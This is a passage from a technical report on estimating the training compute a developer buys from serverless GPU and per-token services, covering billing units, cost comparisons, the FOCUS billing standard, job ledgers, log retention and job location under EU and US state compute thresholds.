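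In *Cost-Performance Analysis*, Barrak, Petrillo and Jaafar (2025) repeated the comparison with newer methods. They trained MobileNet (4.2 million parameters) and ResNet-18 (11.7 million) on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny images. Each of four workers ran 24 functions per epoch (one pass through the data). The GPU version used T4s, the cheapest GPUs Amazon rented out.

Two of the function-based methods, AllReduce and ScatterReduce, come from LambdaML. In AllReduce, one function merges all the updates, and in ScatterReduce, each function merges a share of them. SPIRT averages the updates inside a database, and MLLess sends only the updates that are large enough to matter.

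| Method | MobileNet, cost per epoch | ResNet-18, cost per epoch | MobileNet, training time | MobileNet, final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | $0.054 | $0.081 | 70 minutes | 84.5% |
| SPIRT | $0.066 | $0.146 | 85 minutes | 83.2% |
| MLLess | $0.336 | $0.455 | 190 minutes | 83.5% |
| AllReduce | $0.043 | $0.133 | 1,367 minutes | 85.1% |
| ScatterReduce | $0.042 | $0.125 | 1,652 minutes | 82.1% |

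The case for functions looks weak even for MobileNet, although Barrak and colleagues conclude that functions cost less for such light models. AllReduce and ScatterReduce did cost less per epoch, but both took about 20 times as long as the GPUs to finish training. At the listed rates, the whole AllReduce run would have cost about $10, compared with $2.50 for the GPUs. Barrak and colleagues also leave out the cost of running the databases, and they label the training times inconsistently, sometimes as the time to reach 80 per cent accuracy and sometimes as the time to finish.

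Neither comparison comes close to the scale of a frontier model. A frontier model with 100 billion parameters would be about 24,000 times the size of MobileNet. Four T4s running at their full rated speed for all 70 minutes would have performed about 1.1 × 10^18 FLOP, less than one H100 performs in an hour at 40 per cent utilisation. That total is about one nine-millionth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

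### A serverless interface to a large cluster

Barrak and colleagues expect the next step to be platforms such as Modal and Runpod, which combine GPUs with pay-per-use billing. These platforms don't have the constraints of Lambda functions. A Modal customer can use one line of code to request, say, four machines with eight H100s each. Modal starts all four together or none of them, and connects them with a network that carries up to 3,200 gigabits per second, about 6,000 times the S3 speed in the LambdaML tests. If Modal has to take back one machine during the job, it stops the others and tries again.

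Databricks similarly prepares the GPUs and software, then runs the customer's command once on every machine. In both cases, "serverless" describes how the customer buys the computing, and the job runs on an ordinary cluster.

It is therefore technically possible for a serverless interface to give customers access to a cluster of 3,250 H100s, and their code might barely change. However, the operator would have to find that many chips on one fast network, keep other customers off them and keep them working together for three months. The run would look serverless to the developer, but the operator would have to schedule it much like a reserved cluster. Databricks already lets customers send a job to a named pool of GPUs instead of its on-demand capacity.

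This helps anyone checking a compute total, because the company that scheduled the job must have known how many chips it needed and for how long.

### Work that suits serverless services

Generating text is much easier to divide among machines than pre-training. Each prompt is independent, so one machine can generate a thousand examples without waiting for the others. If a machine fails, the developer loses only the examples in progress. Serverless services are therefore well suited to synthetic data generation and reinforcement learning rollouts, although the machines generating rollouts need updated weights from time to time. Modal markets its platform for data processing, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

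The model still has to fit in memory. A 200 GB model is too big for a single Cloud Run GPU, which has at most 96 GB, but it fits easily on a machine with eight H100s, which have 640 GB in total.

Fine-tuning needs communication between chips, but usually on a smaller scale than pre-training. If fine-tuning takes 1 per cent of the compute of a 10^25 FLOP pre-training run, as Heim and Koessler's 2024 figure suggests, it needs 10^23 FLOP, which would take 46 days on Modal's largest cluster.

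The best available figures for the other work come from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, in a 2025 article written with staff from Google DeepMind. When the EU drafted the AI Act, they write, pre-training accounted for 90 to 99 per cent of training compute. They give several examples of how this has changed:

- **Reinforcement learning:** For DeepSeek's R1-Zero, it took a fifth as much compute as pre-training the base model. The model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 10 to 71 per cent.
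- **Reasoning training:** For OpenAI's o1, this probably took less than 10 per cent of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o. OpenAI has not published the figures, and Epoch AI is not certain that o1 was built on GPT-4o.
- **Synthetic data:** For Microsoft's phi-4, generating it took about 25 per cent of the pre-training compute budget. A different model, GPT-4o, produced the text. Epoch AI calls phi-4 a relatively extreme case.

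Epoch AI also estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute grew four- or fivefold a year. Growth that fast can't last long, since a stage that starts at 10 per cent of pre-training compute would equal it after one tenfold increase. But reasoning training could have become the largest part of the total soon after the article appeared. These percentages describe models from 2025 or earlier, so a developer should use its own records for a newer model.

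Even at the 2025 shares, serverless compute can push a model over a threshold. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model on its own cluster with 7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 30 per cent below the EU threshold. It then uses serverless services for reinforcement learning, which takes a fifth as much compute as pre-training, and for generating private synthetic data, which takes a quarter as much. The total is 1.015 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the threshold.

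The purchased work comes to 3.15 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 2.2 million H100-hours at 40 per cent utilisation. Text generation usually has lower utilisation, so the actual number of hours would probably be higher. The developer could divide most of this work among several services without placing any unusually large order.

A company that owns a frontier-scale cluster may prefer to generate rollouts there, partly because generating them elsewhere means copying unreleased weights onto another company's machines. Developers that are short of chips for a few months, or that start from a model whose weights are already public, seem more likely to buy serverless compute.

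### Joining many small jobs

A developer could also try to get around the size limits by combining about 50 clusters of 64 GPUs. This is impractical with ordinary training because the chips combine their updates after every batch, and the connections between separate jobs are too slow for that. In low-communication training, each cluster instead trains its own copy of the model for many batches before the clusters average their copies and continue from the result.

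Sending a 200 GB copy of a 100-billion-parameter model over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes 160 seconds, and receiving the averaged model takes another 160. That is far too slow to do after every batch, but doing it once an hour would use about 9 per cent of the time. Training would fit in the memory of 64 H100s, which have about 5 TB, since it needs roughly 1.6 TB.

However, the copies drift apart between averages. Training became unstable when Jiang and colleagues tested an early version of this method on MobileNet, so they returned to combining updates after every batch. Later methods handle this drift better, and developers have used them to train language models across separate sites. Dividing the work can still require more passes through the data, which increases the training compute.

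As a rule of thumb, training takes six FLOP per parameter per token, which allows a rough comparison of such a run with the thresholds. Training a 10-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, below even the EU's 10^23 test. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on as many tokens takes about 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 4% of the 10^25 systemic-risk threshold. A 100-billion-parameter model would need about 17 trillion tokens to reach that threshold.

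A run of that size would also produce many records. If 51 clusters ran for 90 days on a service with a seven-day limit per job, the developer would have to submit 663 jobs.

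## What a serverless bill records and leaves out

Each of those 663 jobs would add at least one line to a bill, and what the line records depends on the unit the operator charges in. The invoice is often only a summary, so anyone estimating training compute needs the detailed usage record behind it. Customers may have to export that record themselves. Since 1 April 2026, for example, OpenAI's invoices to enterprise customers no longer include detailed API costs, according to its *How do I export monthly usage details from the API usage dashboard?*

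### The five units

The most useful unit for measuring training compute from a bill is the accelerator-second. Modal's *Pricing as magical as our product* lists a price per second for each type of chip, such as $0.000306 for an A10, a little over a quarter of the H100's rate. A charge at one of these rates identifies the chip and gives the total number of accelerator-seconds. It doesn't show how many chips ran or for how long, because 64 H100s running for an hour cost the same $252.75 as one H100 running for 64 hours. Calculating the operation count requires only the total, so the missing utilisation is a greater problem. Modal charges 1.15 to 1.75 times the base price when a customer selects a region, so a higher rate can show that the customer chose a region, but not which one.

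Modal charges separately for ordinary memory, at $0.00000222 per GiB per second (a GiB is slightly more than a gigabyte). GiB-seconds do not measure arithmetic, but they can help a developer work out how many GPUs a job used and for how long. Suppose a job is billed for 57,600 GPU-seconds and 720,000 GiB-seconds, and the developer knows that it ran on one machine and held 100 GiB of memory throughout. The job must have lasted 7,200 seconds, so it used eight GPUs. This calculation does not work if memory use varied during the job.

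Platform credits are much harder to interpret. Databricks charges in Databricks units (DBUs) for many unrelated services, so a DBU total may include no training at all. At the rates in Databricks' *Serverless DBU consumption by SKU*, 100 DBUs would pay for 25 hours of its smallest database server, 14 GB of logged traffic, or safety filtering for about 4.7 million tokens.

The usage table behind the total is far more informative. In Databricks' *Billable usage system table reference*, each record has a usage type, such as GPU time, tokens or storage space, and can include the machine type, the job and the specific run. Databricks' *Monitor the cost of serverless compute* provides queries that add up serverless usage by job, notebook, user or tag. According to Microsoft's *Billable usage system table reference*, Databricks sends the table to all regions, so a customer can see its worldwide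 usage from any of them.

Tokens, the unit Tinker meters, are explained more fully below. The last unit, a fixed fee per job, would show only that a job took place, and none of the operators described so far sells training that way. The closest case is OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning, which the *Billing guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API* prices at $100 per hour spent in the core training loop for the o4-mini model.

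A bill of $2,400 for that service covers 24 hours of training. If OpenAI used eight H100s at 40 per cent utilisation, the job took 2.7 × 10^20 FLOP. If it used 64 at the same utilisation, the job took 2.2 × 10^21 FLOP, and the customer would pay the same amount.

This table gives the facts that someone could recover from each kind of charge and the usage record behind it.

| Unit and example | Chip type | Chip count | Duration | Utilisation | Tokens | Model | Region |
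|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator-seconds (Modal) | Yes | Only multiplied by time | Only multiplied by chips | No | No | No | Only whether the customer chose one |
| Memory-seconds (Modal) | No | No | Only multiplied by memory | No | No | No | Only whether the customer chose one |
| Credits (Databricks) | If the record gives the machine type | Only multiplied by time, using the DBU rate | Only multiplied by chips, using the DBU rate | No | For services priced by the token | If the customer tagged it | Possibly, from the customer's workspace |
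| Tokens (Tinker) | No | No | Only which hours had usage | No | Yes | Base model | No |
| Hourly training fee (OpenAI) | No | No | Yes | No | No | Base model | No |

### A training run on Tinker

Tinker's three token meters are prefill (reading a prompt), sampling (generating output) and training. Prefill costs less for text that the service has recently processed and still holds in a cache.

Suppose a developer uses reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 17 billion of its 397 billion parameters for each token. Thinking Machines listed the token prices below in autumn 2026. The storage price comes from *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026), a July blog post for Beam, which rents out GPUs and competes with Tinker.

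| Item | Quantity | Price | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill, not cached | 50 million tokens | $1.65 per million | $82.50 |
| Prefill, cached | 150 million tokens | $0.33 per million | $49.50 |
| Sampling | 800 million tokens | $7.50 per million | $6,000 |
| Training | 1 billion tokens | $6.60 per million | $6,600 |
| Checkpoint storage | 500 GB for a month | $0.10 per GB per month | $50 |
| Total | | | $12,782 |

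Almost half of this bill is for generating rollouts. Tinker meters rollouts separately, so the developer can include or exclude them as the relevant law requires. The developer could not do this with a single charge for the whole run.

Thinking Machines' *tinker billing* describes a command that exports a developer's usage, up to 14 days at a time. The export has a row for each combination of hour, usage type, base model, session and user. Developers can also label sessions, and naming the intended model in every label makes the usage much easier to attribute later. Huynh writes that Tinker does not attribute costs to individual runs. The session rows come close, although one session may create several runs. Each row also gives the project the session currently belongs to, so moving a session to another project could change how its past usage appears. Developers therefore have good reason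 to save the exports.

The dollar amounts in the export are estimates before credits and prepaid commitments are applied, so they may not match the invoice. Estimating operations requires the token quantities. Thinking Machines' *tinker.types.BillingUsageEvent* lists the fields in each row, and none of them gives the type or number of chips, running time, utilisation or region.

Tinker also charges its training price for forward-only passes that a training program requests, for example to measure the model's error on test text. These passes skip the backward calculation, so counting every token billed at that price as fully trained would overstate the number of operations.

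The price also depends on the context length the customer chooses, which is the longest text the model can handle at once. Training this Qwen model costs $12.00 per million tokens in the 256K-token version and $6.60 in the 64K-token version, so the price recorded in a row may show which version the developer used. Longer texts take more operations per token, but the surcharge is a poor guide to how many more. It multiplies the price by 1.8 for this model and by 3.2 for the long version of Kimi-K2.6.

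### How charges differ from the work done

Modal's advertised claim that customers never pay for idle resources is fair for the time between jobs. During a job, a customer who pays by the second also pays while the chips load the model or wait for data. Huynh points out that Tinker customers don't pay for waiting. OpenAI charges only for time in the core training loop. The same work could therefore produce different billed times on different services.

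Failures have a similar effect. When a job billed by the second restarts from a checkpoint, the customer pays again for the steps it repeats. Tinker handles recovery itself, and its billing rows have no field for repeated work. If Thinking Machines doesn't charge for repeated steps, its chips perform more operations than one would calculate from the token count. An estimate meant for comparison with a compute threshold can probably leave out this extra work.

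Minimum charges are a small problem by comparison. Modal charges every container (the isolated environment in which a customer's code runs) for at least an eighth of a processor core, or about 0.6 cents an hour. This inflates the processor charge for tiny jobs but does not affect the GPU charge.

Compute is harder to measure when customers share chips, because each customer's chip-hours may not be measured separately. According to Huynh, many Tinker customers share a single copy of a base model in GPU memory. The operator could divide the chips' time among them by token count or in some other way, but each method would give a different answer. For such a service, tokens and model size are a better starting point for estimating compute than chip-hours.

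Free credits can remove a job from the invoice. Modal offers researchers up to $10,000 of free compute, enough for about 2,530 H100-hours at list price. At 40 per cent utilisation, that is 3.6 × 10^21 FLOP, or about a ninth of the lowest EU limit for a company modifying someone else's model. AWS's free allowance is too small to cover a large training job. *Amazon SageMaker AI pricing* lists 50 free hours of training a month for two months, but only on small machines without GPUs.

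Prices also change during a project. According to Huynh, Tinker raised its sampling prices by about 50 per cent and its training prices by about 10 per cent on 17 July 2026. The 800 million sampled tokens in the example would have cost $4,000 the day before and $6,000 the day after. Some prices rose much more. In Huynh's table, the price of sampling from GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, rose by 91 per cent and the price of training it rose by 42 per cent.

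### What $1,000 buys

At current list prices, the same money can buy very different amounts of computation. For a mixture-of-experts model, the number of operations is roughly proportional to the number of tokens times the number of active parameters. The last column of this table gives that product for $1,000 of training on Tinker at each model's standard context length.

| Model | Active parameters | Training price per million tokens | Tokens for $1,000 | Tokens × active parameters |
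|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | $0.44 | 2.27 billion | 1.8 × 10^19 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 17 billion | $1.50 | 667 million | 1.1 × 10^19 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 17 billion | $6.60 | 152 million | 2.6 × 10^18 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 3 billion | $1.177 | 850 million | 2.5 × 10^18 |

A dollar buys about seven times as many operations in the first row as in the last. The middle two models have the same number of active parameters, yet one costs 4.4 times as much to train as the other. If the developer in the earlier example had chosen Inkling 2 Small and used the same numbers of tokens, the bill would have been about $2,370 instead of $12,782, for nearly the same number of operations.

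The price of renting a chip varies too. WaveSpeedAI's *Serverless GPU Pricing* listed an H100 at $3.07 an hour in January 2026. At that price, $1,000 buys 326 hours. The same amount buys 253 hours at Modal's base price, 145 at Modal with the highest regional surcharge, and 143 at Databricks' price on Azure. At 40 per cent utilisation, $1,000 therefore buys between 2.0 × 10^20 and 4.6 × 10^20 FLOP.

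The rule of thumb of six FLOP per parameter per token gives between 1.5 × 10^19 and 1.1 × 10^20 FLOP for the Tinker table. These figures are probably too high, because Tinker does not update the main weights. Even so, the amount of arithmetic that $1,000 buys on these services varies by a factor of about 30.

Some of the variation in price comes from conditions that don't change the amount of computation. OpenAI charges 10 per cent more to process the same tokens in a particular region, for eligible models released since 5 March 2026. Modal triples its rates for processors and memory when it promises not to interrupt the work.

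Spending can still rule out a very large run. At WaveSpeedAI's price and 40 per cent utilisation, 10^25 FLOP would cost about $22 million. A developer whose usage came to $200,000 at list prices, including everything it got free, could hardly have bought that much compute from these services, even with newer chips that do more work per dollar. For a developer closer to the threshold, spending is almost no help in determining whether it crossed it.

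### Storage and transfer charges

Tinker measures storage in gigabyte-hours, according to Thinking Machines' *tinker.types.StorageBillingEvent*. A charge for 720 gigabyte-hours could mean one gigabyte kept for 30 days or 720 gigabytes kept for an hour. Thinking Machines' *tinker.types.CheckpointBillingEvent* describes a separate record that counts checkpoints. Together, the two records give some idea of how often the developer saved its work.

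The size of a checkpoint can show what it is for. An example in Thinking Machines' documentation lists two checkpoints named "final", one of 102 MB for generating text and one of 306 MB for resuming training. *Manage Checkpoints* explains that the second also includes the estimates kept by Adam, a common method of adjusting weights. These estimates are two running averages for every weight being trained, which makes the checkpoint three times as large.

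Neither size shows how much training was done, because a checkpoint takes up the same space after ten updates as after ten million. On Tinker, the checkpoint's size doesn't show the size of the model either, because the checkpoint contains only the add-on. However, its path includes the identifier of the run that made it, which helps to link jobs.

The absence of a storage or transfer charge is weak evidence that a customer didn't store a model or send it elsewhere. Modal's cheapest plan includes 1 TiB of free storage and 1 TiB of free outgoing transfer a month, so a customer could store five copies of a 200 GB model and send each one to another company once without paying for either. Tinker customers can also set checkpoints to expire, after which the storage charge ends but the training still counts.

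### What the operator still holds

The operator may have many of the facts that the bill omits. Thinking Machines, for example, schedules its customers' jobs, so it must have had records, at least briefly, of which chips it used and when. Training on Weights & Biases is free for now, but the company explains how it adds up training GPU-hours over a billing cycle, so it apparently has a way to measure them.

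Some operators share more than they need for billing. OpenAI's *Reviewing API usage and costs* describes a dashboard that can show token usage by the minute, although billing data isn't available at that interval. Prime Intellect's *Token usage and cost for a single RFT run* describes a request that returns the training tokens, inference tokens, base model and status of one reinforcement fine-tuning run. This makes it easier to add up a total than Tinker's hourly rows do, but it still doesn't include information about chips.

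These records may not last. Modal keeps a customer's logs for one day on its cheapest plan and 30 days on the next plan up. An operator's internal scheduling logs might be kept just as briefly, so a developer that expects to need them should ask for them soon after the job ends.

A developer that has lost its token counts can sometimes recover them by recounting the tokens in the original text. The FinOps Foundation, a body for people who manage cloud spending, warns that such counts are only estimates unless the model's maker has published how it splits text into tokens. Even with an exact count, the developer would still need to know how many times the training program processed the tokens.

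### The FOCUS billing standard

The FinOps Open Cost and Usage Specification, or FOCUS (2026), is an open standard that gives billing data from different companies the same columns. Version 1.4 appeared in June 2026, and version 1.5 is in preparation. Computer Weekly's *FinOps Open Cost and Usage Specification (FOCUS) 1.2* reports that version 1.2 extended the standard to online software and platform services and added support for multiple currencies. A shared format would save a lot of work for a developer with jobs on several services.

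FOCUS records the amount a customer used separately from the amount the operator priced. In Microsoft's example, a customer uses a machine for 24 hours and the operator sells time in blocks of 100 hours, so the consumed quantity is 24 and the pricing quantity is 0.24. If a prepaid discount also applies, a third column might contain 6, because the discount counts hours on a machine of a different size. Someone estimating operations should use the consumed quantity and check its unit.

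Under FOCUS, a million input tokens is a consumed quantity with tokens as its unit, while platform credits are a pricing currency that the operator converts into a billed cost. A row priced in credits therefore still needs either a consumed quantity in hours or tokens, or the operator's rate for converting credits into hours or tokens. Microsoft's *Conformance full report* marks the rule for virtual currencies as not applicable to Microsoft's billing data, so the company's exports offer no example of pricing in credits.

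Filtering a bill by cost can also leave out usage. When a customer has paid in advance, the purchase and the later use can be on separate rows, and the usage row may have a billed cost of zero.

| Needed for an estimate | Nearest FOCUS column | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Amount used | Consumed Quantity and Consumed Unit | Hours and tokens are not comparable |
| Chip type and count | SKU Price Details, which describes the item sold | No dedicated column, and contents vary by operator |
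| Duration of a job | Charge Period Start and End | A period is typically an hour or a day |
| Utilisation | None | Capacity Reservation Status shows only whether a customer used its reservation |
| Training or generation | SKU Meter | Useful only if the operator meters them separately |
| Model trained | Resource ID and Tags | Depends on how the operator and customer label jobs |
| Location | Region ID and Region Name | Depends on the operator supplying it |
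| Owner of the machines | Host Provider Name | Names the company, not the machines |

FOCUS has separate columns for the company that owns the machines, the company that sells the service and the company that issues the invoice. The owner column is especially useful for serverless services, because these can be three different companies. Modal customers, for example, can pay through the AWS or Google marketplace for jobs that run on another company's machines. For shared chips, another column can describe how the operator divided a charge among the users.

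FOCUS has no columns for the number of active parameters, the number format used in the arithmetic, or work repeated after a failure. It describes token meters as not tied to hardware and lets each operator decide how to measure tokens. Two operators could follow the standard and still report the same training job in ways that give different compute estimates.

Operators could fill these gaps without waiting for a new version, because the rules in Microsoft's conformance report allow custom columns. An operator that rents out chips could add the chip type, chip count, allocated seconds and average utilisation for each job. A per-token service could add the number of active parameters and separate forward-only passes from full ones.

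## Finding every job behind one model, and where it ran

Even with those extra columns, a bill would cover only one operator's jobs. To total the compute behind a model, a developer needs a job ledger, which is a table with a row for every job that contributed to the model. Each row gives the job's source record, the amount of work and how the rule treats it. Anyone checking someone else's total needs the same table.

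Fernhill, an invented developer, pre-trained a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, using a reserved cluster. By the rule of thumb of six FLOP per parameter per token, that took about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, a tenth below the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Whether the model crosses the threshold therefore depends on the jobs that Fernhill ran before and after pre-training, some of them on other companies' services.

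### The procedure

1. Identify the exact version of the model and everything it descends from. Record a hash of the released weights (a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents) and list any model whose weights it inherited. The European Commission dates a model's lifecycle from the start of the large pre-training run, so a new version number doesn't start a new ledger. The ledger may have to begin earlier than that run, because private synthetic data from before it also counts.
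2. List every account that could have paid for a job. Finance records will show the regular suppliers. They may not show subsidiaries, contractors, purchases through a cloud marketplace or a researcher's expense claims. Free credits involve no payment at all, so someone has to ask each team about them.
3. Export the detailed usage records from each account, and save copies before the operator deletes the originals.
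4. Match the jobs through the checkpoints and datasets that they read and wrote.
5. Mark each job as counted, not counted or uncertain under the law in question, and write down why. Leave the excluded jobs in the ledger so that other people can check the reasons.
6. Look for missing jobs and for work that appears twice.

The fourth step is the hardest when the jobs ran on several services.

### Joining jobs through checkpoints

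A job on one service can use a checkpoint made by a job on another, but the two jobs are billed separately. Storage records can still link them.

Suppose Fernhill's storage log shows that a job wrote the final weights at 14:05 on 3 June. The log also records the job's credential, and the cluster's records show which job was running under that credential at the time. Earlier log entries show that the same job had read a previous checkpoint and a folder of rollouts. Fernhill can use the write entry for each of those files to find the job that produced it, and keep working backward until it reaches a job that started from random weights or from weights that another company supplied.

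File names are weak evidence, because people rename files and programs often overwrite a checkpoint called "latest". Hashes are much better evidence. If the file one job wrote has the same hash as the file another job read, the contents are the same, whichever companies stored them. Switching on versioning also helps, because the storage service then keeps the old copy when a job overwrites a file.

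A checkpoint's size is a quick check on which model it belongs to. Fernhill's weights take two bytes each in a 16-bit format. For each weight, a checkpoint for resuming training commonly adds a more precise copy and Adam's two running averages, at four bytes each.

Weights only: 100 billion × 2 bytes = 200 GB

Weights and optimiser data: 100 billion × (2 + 4 + 4 + 4) bytes = 1.4 TB

The larger checkpoint is seven times the size of the smaller one. In the Tinker example it was three times the size, because the larger checkpoint held no second copy of the weights and stored everything at the same precision.

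If a storage account grows in steps of about 1.4 TB, it is probably receiving checkpoints from which Fernhill could resume training. Steps of 200 GB suggest weights for generating text. A 1.4 TB checkpoint that matches no job in the ledger is a good reason to search for another account, but it isn't proof, because the 16-bit weights of a 700-billion-parameter model would also take up 1.4 TB. The check also fails for services that train only a small add-on, such as Tinker and Azure's fine-tuning service.

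Some services record part of a model's ancestry. On Azure, the name of a fine-tuned model combines the name of the base model with the ID of the job that made it, according to Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*. The customer can then select that model as the starting point for another job. But customers can copy checkpoints between subscriptions, so a job and its ancestor may appear on different bills. Muralidharan's *Azure Open-AI Fine-Tuning API Updates* (2025) also announced copying between regions.

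Separate lineage tools, such as the open-source program MLflow, can record the settings and results of jobs on several services. They only cover code that sends them data, and the records last only as long as the team running the tool keeps them.

### What the logs keep

The storage log in Fernhill's example exists only if someone switched it on. AWS's *Working with CloudTrail event history* describes a free, automatic record of management events, such as creating or deleting a machine. AWS's *Enabling CloudTrail event logging for S3 buckets and objects* explains that customers must turn on logging for reads and writes of individual files, at extra cost. Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview* describes a similar division.

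Generated text is harder to trace than a checkpoint, because a call to a per-token service leaves no file until the customer's program saves the answer. Labels make calls easier to trace. On Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, customers can attach a project or team name to each call and then analyse usage by that name, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock expands support for request-level usage attribution* (2026). The names appear in Bedrock's invocation logs, which are off by default, according to AWS's *Unlocking AI flexibility in Switzerland*. Customers attach the label when making the call, so a developer that starts labelling today still has to trace earlier calls some other way.

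| Record | Automatic? | Kept for | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS event history | Yes | 90 days | Reads and writes of files |
| AWS file access logs | No | As long as the customer keeps them | Anything before the customer switched them on |
| AWS Bedrock invocation logs | No | As long as the customer keeps them | Regions where the customer did not enable them |
| Google Cloud administrative logs | Yes | 400 days, fixed | Reads and writes of files |
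| Google Cloud data access logs | Only for BigQuery, a database service | 30 days, unless the customer changes it | Files that anyone can read |
| Modal application logs | Yes | 1 day on the cheapest plan, 30 on the next | Anything the customer's code does not print |

These periods are short compared with a training project. When a 90-day pre-training run ends, AWS is about to drop the first day's records from its event history. Google customers can extend the 30-day period to as much as 3,650 days, according to Google Cloud's *Best practices for Cloud Audit Logs*. Ten years is a reasonable choice for logs of checkpoints and training data, since the EU expects providers to monitor compute throughout a model's life.

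Searching can be slow even when the records survive. Each search of the AWS event history covers one account in one region, so a developer with five accounts, each active in six regions, needs 30 searches. AWS suggests collecting file-access logs from many storage buckets in one separate account.

Developers should also give each platform its own credential for reading their storage. Google Cloud hides a machine's address in the log if the machine belongs to another organisation, is on Google's cloud and has no public network address. The log still shows which account made each successful read, but if Fernhill's cluster and its serverless platform used the same account, Fernhill might not be able to tell their reads apart.

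### Fernhill's ledger

Before pre-training, a Fernhill subsidiary paid a per-token service to generate 2 trillion tokens of synthetic text. It kept the best 0.5 trillion, did not publish them, and added them to the pre-training data. After pre-training, Fernhill generated 3 trillion rollout tokens on serverless accelerators. It selected 1 trillion of them and used them to update the model on its reserved cluster. A researcher also used free credits to test the finished model.

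| Job | Service and account | Amount | Link to the model | Treatment for the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic text | Per-token service, subsidiary's account | 2 trillion tokens generated, 0.5 trillion kept | Pre-training read the kept files | Count all 2 trillion |
| Pre-training | Reserved cluster, Fernhill's account | 15 trillion tokens, including the 0.5 trillion | Wrote the first series of checkpoints | Count |
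| Rollouts | Serverless accelerators, Fernhill's account | 3 trillion tokens generated | Read the checkpoints and wrote files that the updates used | Probably count all 3 trillion |
| Updates | Reserved cluster, Fernhill's account | 1 trillion of the rollout tokens | Wrote the released weights | Count |
| Evaluation | Serverless accelerators, researcher's free credits | 10 billion tokens | Read the released weights; no training job used the results | Leave out |

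Under the state laws, the first row would be uncertain, because their definitions don't mention synthetic data.

The amounts in the table are all in tokens, but adding them up would be meaningless. Generating a token takes fewer operations than training on it, and the model that wrote the synthetic text may have been a different size from Fernhill's.

### Missing jobs and double counting

If Fernhill had searched only its own accounts, it would have missed the subsidiary's job. The pre-training files would have shown that a job was missing, because 0.5 trillion of their tokens would not have matched any job Fernhill had found. But the files alone would not have shown the other 1.5 trillion tokens. Without the subsidiary's usage record, Fernhill would count only a quarter of the generated text.

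Step numbers in checkpoint names can reveal other gaps. If one job wrote a checkpoint at step 4,000 and the next job started from step 5,500, another job must have done the 1,500 steps in between. For the reserved cluster, Fernhill can subtract the hours in its job records from the hours it paid for. The difference should be idle time, and an unusually large one needs an explanation.

Double counting is just as easy. The 15 trillion pre-training tokens already include the 0.5 trillion synthetic ones, so a separate row for training on the synthetic text would count the same work twice. One trillion rollout tokens, however, belong in both the rollout row and the update row, because the accelerators first generated them and later trained on them.

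A single job can also leave several records. Fernhill's rollouts might appear in the platform operator's usage export, on a marketplace invoice and in the training program's own log. The ledger should have one row for the job, with all three records attached. Fernhill can check the records against each other but must not add them together.

The European Commission's general rule covers all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities. This implies that if Fernhill also used the synthetic text to train a second model, the full 2 trillion tokens would count toward each model. Splitting them equally would understate both totals. Fernhill's totals for the two models could therefore add up to more compute than it bought, though this probably isn't double counting.

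### Where a job ran

The region on a bill often shows only where the customer sent the request. In an example from AWS, a customer called a Claude model through the Zurich region on 7 October 2025, and AWS processed the request in Spain. The log entry listed Zurich as the region and Spain in an additional field, inferenceRegion.

Anyone who used the first field would put the work in the wrong country. They couldn't detect the mistake from the price, because AWS sets it by the region where the customer makes the call. With a geographic profile, AWS chooses a region within an area such as the EU. With a global profile, it can choose any of its supported commercial regions, and the customer pays about 10 per cent less. Either kind can send requests to regions that the customer never enabled, so a list of enabled regions doesn't show where the work could have gone. The log entries stay in the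 region where the customer made the call, so the developer knows where to search for them.

That example concerns text generation, but training jobs can move as well. Azure's fine-tuning service offers three types of training. Standard training runs in the customer's chosen region. With Global training, Microsoft may run the job elsewhere, and it copies the data and weights to wherever the training happens. Developer training uses idle machines, may stop and resume, and has no guaranteed location. In April 2026, Microsoft extended Global training to reinforcement fine-tuning of OpenAI's o4-mini, which customers could start from 13 regions at a lower price per token than Standard training (Microsoft, 2026). A customer using the Sweden Central region could therefore start two identical jobs, one Standard and one Global, and only the Standard job would be certain to run there.

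When customers use a Global deployment to run a model, Microsoft keeps stored data in the chosen geography but may process it in another, so the storage location doesn't establish where the processing happened.

With Modal, one job can involve several places. Requests pass through Virginia by default, and Modal stores application logs in the United States, but the container may run on any of several clouds around the world. The training data might be in the customer's own bucket somewhere else. The customer's code can detect where it is running. Modal's *Environment variables* lists the variables Modal sets in every container, including the cloud provider, the region and the container's ID. The code should print these when each job starts, and the developer should save them outside Modal before the logs expire.

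A Modal customer can also pin a job to a region. Modal does not move a pinned job, even if the region runs out of capacity, so the saved setting is better evidence of where the job ran than the bill is. A Tinker customer would have to ask Thinking Machines where a job ran.

### When location matters

Location does not affect the number of operations or whether they count toward a threshold. If Fernhill places its model on the EU market, its rollouts count the same whether they ran in Spain or Virginia. The three state definitions of a frontier model don't depend on where the machines are either.

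Other duties do depend on where a job ran. If the training text contains personal data, sending it to another country may trigger data-protection rules, and Modal leaves customers to choose settings that comply. US export controls restrict where advanced chips can go. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) reported that the US government was also considering limits on Chinese developers' remote use of American cloud services. Under such limits, the customer's location would matter as well as the machine's.

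The position is less clear in New York and Illinois, where a large frontier developer needs a disclosure statement on file to develop a frontier model. If an operator sent one of Fernhill's jobs to a data centre in Illinois, someone might argue that Fernhill had developed the model there. Neither state's law addresses automatic routing, and Fernhill might not know that the job had run there.

Location also affects enforcement. Lehdonvirta and colleagues argue that states have more power over machines on their own territory, because other states may contest attempts to enforce a law abroad. A regulator that wanted to inspect the machines that supplied the reported compute would therefore need to know where they were, even if the threshold ignored location.

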